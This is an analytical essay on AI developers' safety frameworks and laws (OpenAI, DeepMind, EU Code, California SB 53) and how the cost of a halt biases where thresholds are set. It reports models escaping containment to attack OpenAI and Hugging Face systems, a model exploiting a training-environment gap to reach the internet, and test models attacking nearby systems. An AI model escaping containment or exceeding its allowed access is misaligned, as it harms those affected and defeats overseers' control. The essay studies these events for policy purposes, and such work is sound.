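OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards even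 during development.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requirement lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard down, which is much easier than meeting it. Another clause partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that without a stated level of assurance the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

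Misalignment has no threshold of its own. It comes in mainly through cybersecurity, because OpenAI must have safeguards against a misaligned model before it uses a High-level cyber model widely inside the company. To show that those safeguards are good enough, it can rely on one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own
- it has good values
- it reliably follows instructions
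- people and other AI systems would catch it
- it lacks the access it would need to do harm

In OpenAI's policy, the evidence for good values includes "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming", which is typical-case evidence. The evidence for oversight comes closer to worst-case assurance, since testers may train a deliberately hostile agent and check that the monitors catch it. OpenAI can choose which claims to use. Its examples apply only to the High threshold, and it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical threshold.

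OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI would call a model Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A threefold speedup would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's second criterion.

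OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises them but cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The policy also makes an exception based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm the release, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

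### Astra and the August pauses

The first real test of the clause came after a security failure in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have reached the threshold at which it had promised to halt.

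On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required.

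Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It gave the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons.

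| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | When | Main cause | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August | It could not rule out Critical ability | Moved the work to more secure systems |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | The July incident, with the Astra finding adding urgency | Strengthened isolation and monitoring |
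| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both of these, and a lack of evidence of alignment | Set new safety and security requirements |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A new containment failure | Found the cause and added two barriers |

OpenAI came closest to stopping for lack of assurance when it put the largest run on hold. In August it said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the restart, it mentioned new requirements for the safety and security of the training environment and did not say what the additional evidence was. OpenAI may well have gathered some, since it had been running smaller experiments for that purpose, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence was the reason it restarted the run.

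*Path to Astra* also announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Officially, OpenAI reached the threshold and obtained the assurance on the same day, so no halt was required.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it had been preparing since 7 August and had delayed parts of Astra's development in the meantime. Under its policy, it should start work on safeguards before a formal finding, and a developer that is ready on time has no reason to stop. This reply is weaker because OpenAI itself decided when the threshold was reached, what the standard was and whether Astra met it, while it was still rewriting the policy. Most of that policy dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

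The evidence about Astra was encouraging, but most of it concerned typical behaviour rather than the worst case. In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack 56% of the time. Astra never did, but a model that recognised the temptation as a test would also have held back.

The results for misuse are easier to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. If a user could make ten independent attempts of that kind, the chance that at least one got past the model's refusals would be

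1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent of one another, and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. A worst-case argument would have to rest mainly on the classifiers and monitoring.

Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That seems right for August. OpenAI held back particular kinds of work for a few weeks and knew roughly what engineering it had to do before resuming.

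### The September pause and safety cases

The second pause was broader, and an incident clearly caused it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in a restricted training environment and got limited internet access.

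The Japanese news summary *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the response. Monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule covered this run, they far exceeded the limit. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

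OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would go well beyond a rule that applies only to releases. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation.

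In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model during research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also wrote that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

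OpenAI therefore continues without the assurance it admits it lacks, and relies on containment. During research it keeps frontier models off the internet, monitors everything they produce and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. This is a serious attempt to plan for a hostile model, but the July and September failures cast doubt on any claim that the containment is complete.

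OpenAI has to depend more on alignment once staff start using a model in their ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. It lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its precautions for Astra. This process gives OpenAI a chance to stop, but the tests have the same limits as all behavioural testing.

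On 30 November OpenAI proposed that its rivals adopt similar checkpoints. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

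*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's plan does not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Downes's short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of the plan as it stands, but that could change. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. AISI has found that monitoring is getting harder, so a demanding version of the check could stop developers fairly soon.

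### Google DeepMind's framework

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before externally releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, called critical capability levels. The case has to show that DeepMind has reduced the risk to a manageable level. This version also extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities, which could do damage without being released to the public.

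The framework addresses misalignment by defining two levels of what DeepMind calls instrumental reasoning, which covers the same stealth and situational awareness as its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the first level, DeepMind would automatically monitor the model's reasoning. At the second, the model could undermine human control despite that monitoring, and DeepMind left the response to further research. A strict requirement would halt development at the second level, but DeepMind did not commit to stopping.

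The first version of DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, mentioned pausing development if protections were not ready. It also allowed DeepMind to take other measures instead, such as more precise tests.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has the closest thing to a legal assurance requirement now in force. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks, which include loss of control, are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, the company must reduce them before continuing, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

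This covers development as well as release, and puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that cannot tell whether its model is acceptably safe should stop. But the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, provided it defines levels of risk in advance, justifies them and leaves a safety margin. It does not have to assume that the model has hidden bad goals, so it could accept an argument like Anthropic's for Opus 4.6 and continue.

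OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to European and Californian rules, applies its risk process to models the company has released and, "in some cases internally", to models that might circumvent oversight. A process centred on released models could let a developer finish training a dangerous model before it has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the AI Act, a company that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it can choose another way to show that it has done so.

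The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict a model or take it off the European market. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. If the company expected a new model to bring in another €10 billion a year, a six-month delay would lose it €5 billion. The fine alone might not persuade the company to wait, but losing access to the European market might. Neither penalty would physically stop a training run in the United States.

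In its August announcements, OpenAI attributes its pauses to the July incident and its own policy and does not mention the Code, so the pauses are not evidence that Measure 4.2 has stopped anything.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to requiring assurance in 2024. As first introduced, Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to determine, before training a very large model, whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous abilities. A developer that couldn't rule them out could still have trained the model, but only with a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" against the worst outcomes.

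In August 2024 legislators replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care". The change matters for a de facto pause because assurance depends on what the developer knows about the model, while care depends on how the developer behaves. A company that runs every available test, hires the best reviewers, and still can't tell whether its model is hiding dangerous goals has probably taken reasonable care, but it has no assurance. A gap in the science can therefore stop development under an assurance standard, but usually not under a care standard, because nobody is careless for failing to use a method that doesn't exist.

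The final bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. This could have stopped a release, but enforcers would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which would have been difficult in the grey zone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

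Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use.

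SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, though it sets no assurance standard. A voluntary promise to halt can therefore become a legal duty if the framework includes it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what a company earning $40 billion a year makes in 13 minutes.

A company can also decide which promises to put in the document. When OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If the halting clause is one of those practices, breaking it might not violate SB 53. A developer can change its published framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause.

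New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. When the law takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

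### Which rules could halt development

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must show | What stops otherwise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical clause | Critical ability in one of three areas | It has specified safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Further development | The chief executive, subject to the board |
| DeepMind's 2025 framework | A critical capability level | An adequate safety case | Release and some large internal deployments | The company |
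| EU Code, Measure 4.2 | A model with systemic risk | The risks are acceptable | Development, release or use | The company, with the Commission enforcing the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Size of training run and revenue | It has published a framework and follows it | Nothing automatically | The state can seek fines |

OpenAI's clause and Measure 4.2 could each produce a de facto pause, because both apply to development and require the developer to act before it continues. Measure 4.2 is stronger because OpenAI can't rewrite it and an outside authority can penalise a company that ignores the law behind it. Both would reliably stop a company that admitted it could not make an honest case, but because the developer is the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough, they might not stop one that overestimated its case.

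DeepMind's framework is more likely to delay a release than to halt training. SB 53 requires disclosure and holds companies to what they disclose, and the RAISE Act will do much the same. Disclosure can still make a halt more likely, because public incident reports give legislators, customers and employees reasons to demand one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The bill would work as an assurance requirement only if showing that a system is safe could lift the ban or end the pause. A ban based only on capabilities would still apply to a system with a good safety case. Amodei's legislative proposals, which are also not law, would slow development without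 banning it.

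## How the prospect of a halt shifts where people put the threshold

Under most of these rules, the developer that would have to stop is also the first to judge whether its models have reached the threshold. If it expects a long halt, it has a reason to set the threshold higher or to conclude that its models fall below it. It can do so without being dishonest, because where to set a threshold under uncertainty depends partly on the consequences of reaching it.

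Suppose reviewers put the probability that a model is dangerous at p. If they declare the threshold crossed and the model is harmless, they cause a needless halt, which costs C. If they let a dangerous model through, the harm is H. They should declare the threshold crossed when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, so p > C / (C + H)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers should declare a model dangerous once they are 10% sure. Suppose a declaration then triggers a two-year halt instead of a few weeks of security work, making a false alarm nine times worse than before. The same reviewers, looking at the same model, should wait until they are 50% sure, because the two errors are now equally bad.

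A developer also weighs these losses differently from the public, since it bears most of the losses from a halt but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If it counts all of C and a tenth of H, the original 10% threshold rises to 53%.

A developer can avoid a halt by raising the threshold, changing how it measures the threshold, declining to declare it crossed, accepting weaker assurance of safety, counting only the risk it adds beyond what its rivals already pose, or including an escape clause. Companies and legislators have done each of these, though often for other reasons as well.

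### Raising the line

In October 2024, while its promise to pause was still in force, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced its entry-level researcher threshold with a higher one based on the pace of AI progress. The 2026 change is weaker evidence that the prospect of a halt leads companies to move their thresholds, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same document, so crossing the old threshold would no longer have required it to pause.

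A company can also raise a threshold by narrowing what it covers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The threshold now covers models that can replace scarce experts, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. A model that made a team work five times faster might not meet the threshold if the team already had such an expert.

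How much time a higher line gives a developer depends on how fast models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If a threshold is set as a time horizon, then

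delay = 3.6 months × log₂(factor by which the line rises)

| Line rises by a factor of | Models reach it later by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months |
| 16 | 14.4 months |
| 100 | 24 months |

The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A threshold 16 times higher would be 432 hours, or about 11 working weeks, and models would reach it in early 2028. To avoid a 24-month halt entirely, a developer would have to raise the threshold about a hundredfold, to a task that takes a skilled person more than a year. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor way to give safety researchers time, because a sixteenfold increase gives them 14 more months, after which they have to provide assurance for a model that can work alone on tasks 16 times as long.

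The doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A sixteenfold rise would therefore mean a delay of 13 to 16 months. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 4.3 months of progress. A developer that used the lowest estimate instead of the highest could reach the same written threshold almost nine months later.

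These horizons come largely from software tasks and don't measure how well a model can hide its goals. Models might reach a threshold for deception sooner or later than one for long tasks, and a developer has even more room to interpret the deception threshold in whatever way suits it.

### Changing the measure

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends mainly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why that is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic, and is expressing only a personal opinion.

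In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. To reach the 81-fold gain that counts as a doubled pace without any extra computation, researchers must make algorithms 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as their labour. If only the labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up:

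3² = 9

Cotra estimates a fourfold to ninefold increase in labour. The figure today might be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

On these figures, AI multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about 10 and the pace of progress by about 2. AI would have passed a "twofold" threshold based on labour long before November, when people were still arguing about the one based on pace. The pace of progress matters more for whether governments can keep up, while the share of work that AI does matters more for how much a misaligned model could sabotage.

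According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic also describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Mowshowitz reports that the company is most worried about a year in which training becomes between a thousand and ten billion times as effective, which would take roughly 3 to 10 years at the normal rate of 9 times a year. The doubling is below that level, as a threshold should be. But a company can cross an early warning and carry on without seeming to have done anything wrong.

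### Declining to declare the line crossed

In its public August report, Anthropic put its research speed-up below 2, but it acknowledged in the private version that the figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. OpenAI announced the Critical finding for Astra and the adequate safeguards on the same day.

Mowshowitz expects companies to keep changing thresholds, or finding ways to ignore them, when a model technically crosses one but seems harmless. He also expects a company to act if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to detect, even if it technically falls short. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule that a model is about to trigger, even if the company now thinks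 obeying it would be silly.

The distinction between early and late revisions is useful because outsiders can draw it without guessing anyone's motives. A company that revises a threshold a year before any model is near it probably doesn't yet know which version would suit it, whereas a company with a model waiting for release does.

### Accepting less assurance

California's legislators weakened SB 1047 in 2024 by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A company can weaken a vague standard without changing its text by interpreting it less strictly. Karnofsky says that people at Anthropic disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and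 he thinks the company probably met this less strict version even without some of the measures it had worked hardest on. Anthropic adopted the less strict interpretation in May 2025.

Switching to marginal risk weakens the standard in another way. Suppose five companies have models that could help someone make a weapon. The first model creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each further one adds only 1 percentage point, because an attacker needs only one model. The total risk is 14%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 1 point. Those reductions add up to 5 points, so no company accounts for the other 9.

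The argument works less well for misalignment. A rival's misaligned model does not make a company's own misaligned model any safer, so the company's model mostly adds to the total risk. A company could still argue that a catastrophe caused by a rival would make its own restraint pointless, but that bears on whether to stop, not on whether its model is safe.

OpenAI's policy allows the company to weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without similar ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic's rule is better because it lets readers see both the absolute risk and the added risk.

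Escape clauses let a company keep a strict threshold and a strict standard on paper. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's old policy always contained language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Few people seem to have read the policy as conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of scaling policies, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

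He considered keeping the old policy until the company needed to invoke the clause, but decided against it. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and changing the policy at the last moment might have sent rivals a worse signal. He also thought the company might need to invoke the clause fairly soon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the replacement, and a flexible policy makes an escape clause less necessary.

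### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds for weapons or automated research. He thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" and do the public little good. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. When assessing models, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that they lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

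His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he advised on how to carry out the policy and publicly said something unflattering about his employer. But he was also defending a change he had been pushing for, and his case is stronger if the old policy was distorting people's judgement.

His statement that nobody made an unreasonable call is weaker evidence. He has a financial interest in the company, and people are bad at noticing bias in their own judgement. This kind of pressure can also influence many small decisions that are each defensible, such as which survey answers to query and how to treat blank ones.

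METR's reviews allow a partial check. Both faults it found, the miscounted survey answer in February and the understated speed-up in August, made the models look further from the threshold. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and reviewers who expect understatement will look harder for it. Fear of a compulsory halt can't easily explain the August wording, because Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low.

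Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once a finding no longer had such serious consequences. Less than nine months after removing the promise, the company declared that its research threshold had been met. That fits his prediction, but the models had improved a great deal by then, and Anthropic was preparing a share offering, which gave it a separate reason to disclose.

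If he is right, anyone writing a threshold faces an awkward choice, because a finding that costs the developer little also protects the public less. The protection that a threshold offers is roughly

chance that someone declares it crossed × risk removed by what follows

Suppose a halt would remove 5 percentage points of risk, but the developer would admit to crossing the line only 20% of the time. The rule would then remove 1 point on average. If crossing the line led only to an outside review, which removes 2 points, and the developer admitted it 90% of the time, this weaker rule would remove 1.8 points. If someone else declared the halt, and did so 90% of the times the line was crossed, the original rule would remove 4.5 points. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Karnofsky's evidence supports two different reforms. Anthropic reduced the consequences of crossing the line,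 but it could also have let someone else decide whether the line had been crossed.

### Where people who want a halt put the line

People who want development to stop have the opposite incentive. Someone who would welcome a halt even if the model were harmless sets C at zero or less, so under the formula they should declare the threshold crossed no matter how small the danger.

Habryka is unusually open about valuing an early halt for reasons other than the danger at the time. He would have supported a short pause in the past few years mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely, though he doesn't think it would have been useful on its own. Asked for the ideal time to stop, he says he would probably have chosen the capability level he expected models to reach in early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have thought that level more than three years away. He didn't expect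 governments to be anywhere near ready to coordinate a global pause by then.

He wrote this after Anthropic's February rewrite, so his line was about a year ahead of the models available then. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so one of the best-known critics of conditional pauses would have allowed quite a lot of further development. Because he defined the line by capability, faster progress than he expected would make the halt come sooner.

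| Who | Where they would stop | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Below the 2025 frontier | Nobody can recognise the last safe step, and a later halt is harder to enforce |
| Habryka | The level he expected in early 2027 | Earlier short pauses would mainly have helped by making later ones likelier |
| Plan A | AI that matches top human experts, around 2035 | Control should work until then, and AI can help with alignment |
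| Karnofsky | No line fixed in advance for a company acting alone | Nobody can define the right circumstances well enough |
| Amodei | If Anthropic comes to believe that safe development is impossible | He expects people to be able to build AI safely |

Where people put the threshold depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is and partly on what they expect a halt to achieve. Scher and colleagues want an early threshold partly because chips will spread and make a halt harder to enforce, a reason that doesn't depend on any model's abilities.

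Advocates can reasonably want an early halt for political reasons, provided they state them. But if they present a line chosen for those reasons as a measurement of danger, and models cross it without anything bad happening, people will trust the next warning less. The argument that governments should stop now because they will be less able to later still holds if today's models turn out to be harmless.

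Readers can allow for both kinds of bias by giving more weight to findings that go against the speaker's interest. A developer that says its model has crossed a threshold that would require it to halt development deserves more attention than one that says its model hasn't. The same goes for an advocate of a halt who says a model is safe.

### Whether feasibility should count

Karnofsky thinks that the prospect of a halt should affect where the threshold is set. In his account, the old requirements described what would make risks low, with little attention to whether anyone could do it. He had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible. He now thinks the best targets are "ambitious but achievable". He gives the example of Anthropic's target for resisting misuse, which got many busy teams to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The higher security goals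 were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

He adds that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry.

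These are good reasons to give engineers achievable goals, but they don't determine how much assurance a capability requires. If a bridge can bear 10 tonnes and the only ambulance weighs 12, the driver may be right to cross, but the posted limit should stay at 10.

A developer near a threshold likewise has to decide how strong the evidence of safety must be for a model with these abilities, and what to do if that evidence is missing. The required strength depends on the harm the model could do, while the response to missing evidence depends heavily on how harmful a halt would be. In the following example, a halt with a harm of 1% is as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe.

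| Situation | Risk if the developer proceeds | Risk if it halts | Cost of the halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone halts | 2% | 0.5% | 1% | Halt |
| Everyone halts, but at a higher cost | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | Proceed |
| The developer halts alone | 2% | 1.8% | 1% | Proceed |

A halt is worthwhile when the risk it removes exceeds its cost. In the top row, it removes 1.5 points of risk and costs 1. In the middle row, it removes the same amount but costs 2, and in the bottom row it removes only 0.2. The developer can therefore be right to proceed in the middle and bottom rows, but the model is no safer in those cases, because the risk of proceeding is 2% in all three.

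A developer that confuses the two questions will say its evidence is adequate when it means that it would lose too much by stopping. Governments, customers and rivals then lack the information they need to reduce those losses, for example by agreeing to halt together. If the developer keeps the questions separate, it says that it lacks the assurance and is going ahead anyway, and explains why. METR asked for that admission in its original escape clause.

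Anthropic's current policy partly separates what safety requires from what the company will do, because it presents its recommendations for the industry separately from its own plans. Karnofsky objected to having two plans when both told staff what to work on, but a statement of what safety requires doesn't have to do that.

The distinction matters most for alignment, where Karnofsky acknowledges that no one can promise much. He sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risk from superintelligent AI very well, perhaps with AI's help, but also a real chance that companies will have nothing better than "an educated guess about the level of risk". In the second case, an educated guess would meet a standard based on feasibility.

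Feasibility can still affect the standard in a limited way. If two kinds of evidence would give equal confidence, a regulator should accept the cheaper one. If a method will take ten years to develop, that is a reason to start work on it well before models reach the threshold. But supporters of a halt should not defend a standard that is stricter than the danger warrants on the grounds that nobody can meet it.

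### Who should set the line and judge it

Since the prospect of a halt biases developers and advocates in opposite directions, neither should have the final say on whether a model has crossed a threshold, though developers still have to supply most of the evidence. Anthropic itself says in version 3.4 of its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Until governments require this, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work voluntarily.

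Anthropic's current arrangements fall well short of that. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, and therefore whether the company must get an outside review. It also chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

The terms for reviewers have been improving. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. For the November study of research speed, METR saw far more and had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. But because of those redactions, the public has to trust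 METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Under a stricter separation, an outside body could define the threshold and the tests before the developer trained the model, when nobody yet knew which definition would suit the developer. The developer would run the tests and hand over the results, including unfavourable ones, and the outside body would repeat a sample of the tests. It would then rule on whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the evidence of safety was good enough. If the evidence fell short, a government could still let the developer proceed because a halt would do too much damage, but it would have to say publicly that it was accepting the risk.

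An outside judge would have its own bias. A regulator that is blamed for every disaster but gets little blame for delayed medicines might count the whole of H and only a tenth of C. In the original example, it would declare the threshold crossed at a probability of about 1% instead of the correct 10%. This is a version of Ball's complaint about the FDA. It would help if a separate body, accountable for both kinds of mistake, decided whether to proceed, because the judge could then be cautious about the evidence without automatically stopping everything.

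Speed is a harder problem for outside reviewers. METR published its review of the automated research section nearly four months after the date that Anthropic's August report covered. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models roughly doubled during that period. An outside body that starts work only when a company publishes a report will usually be judging the previous generation of models. To keep up, it would need continuous access to the developer's tests and enough staff to use that access.
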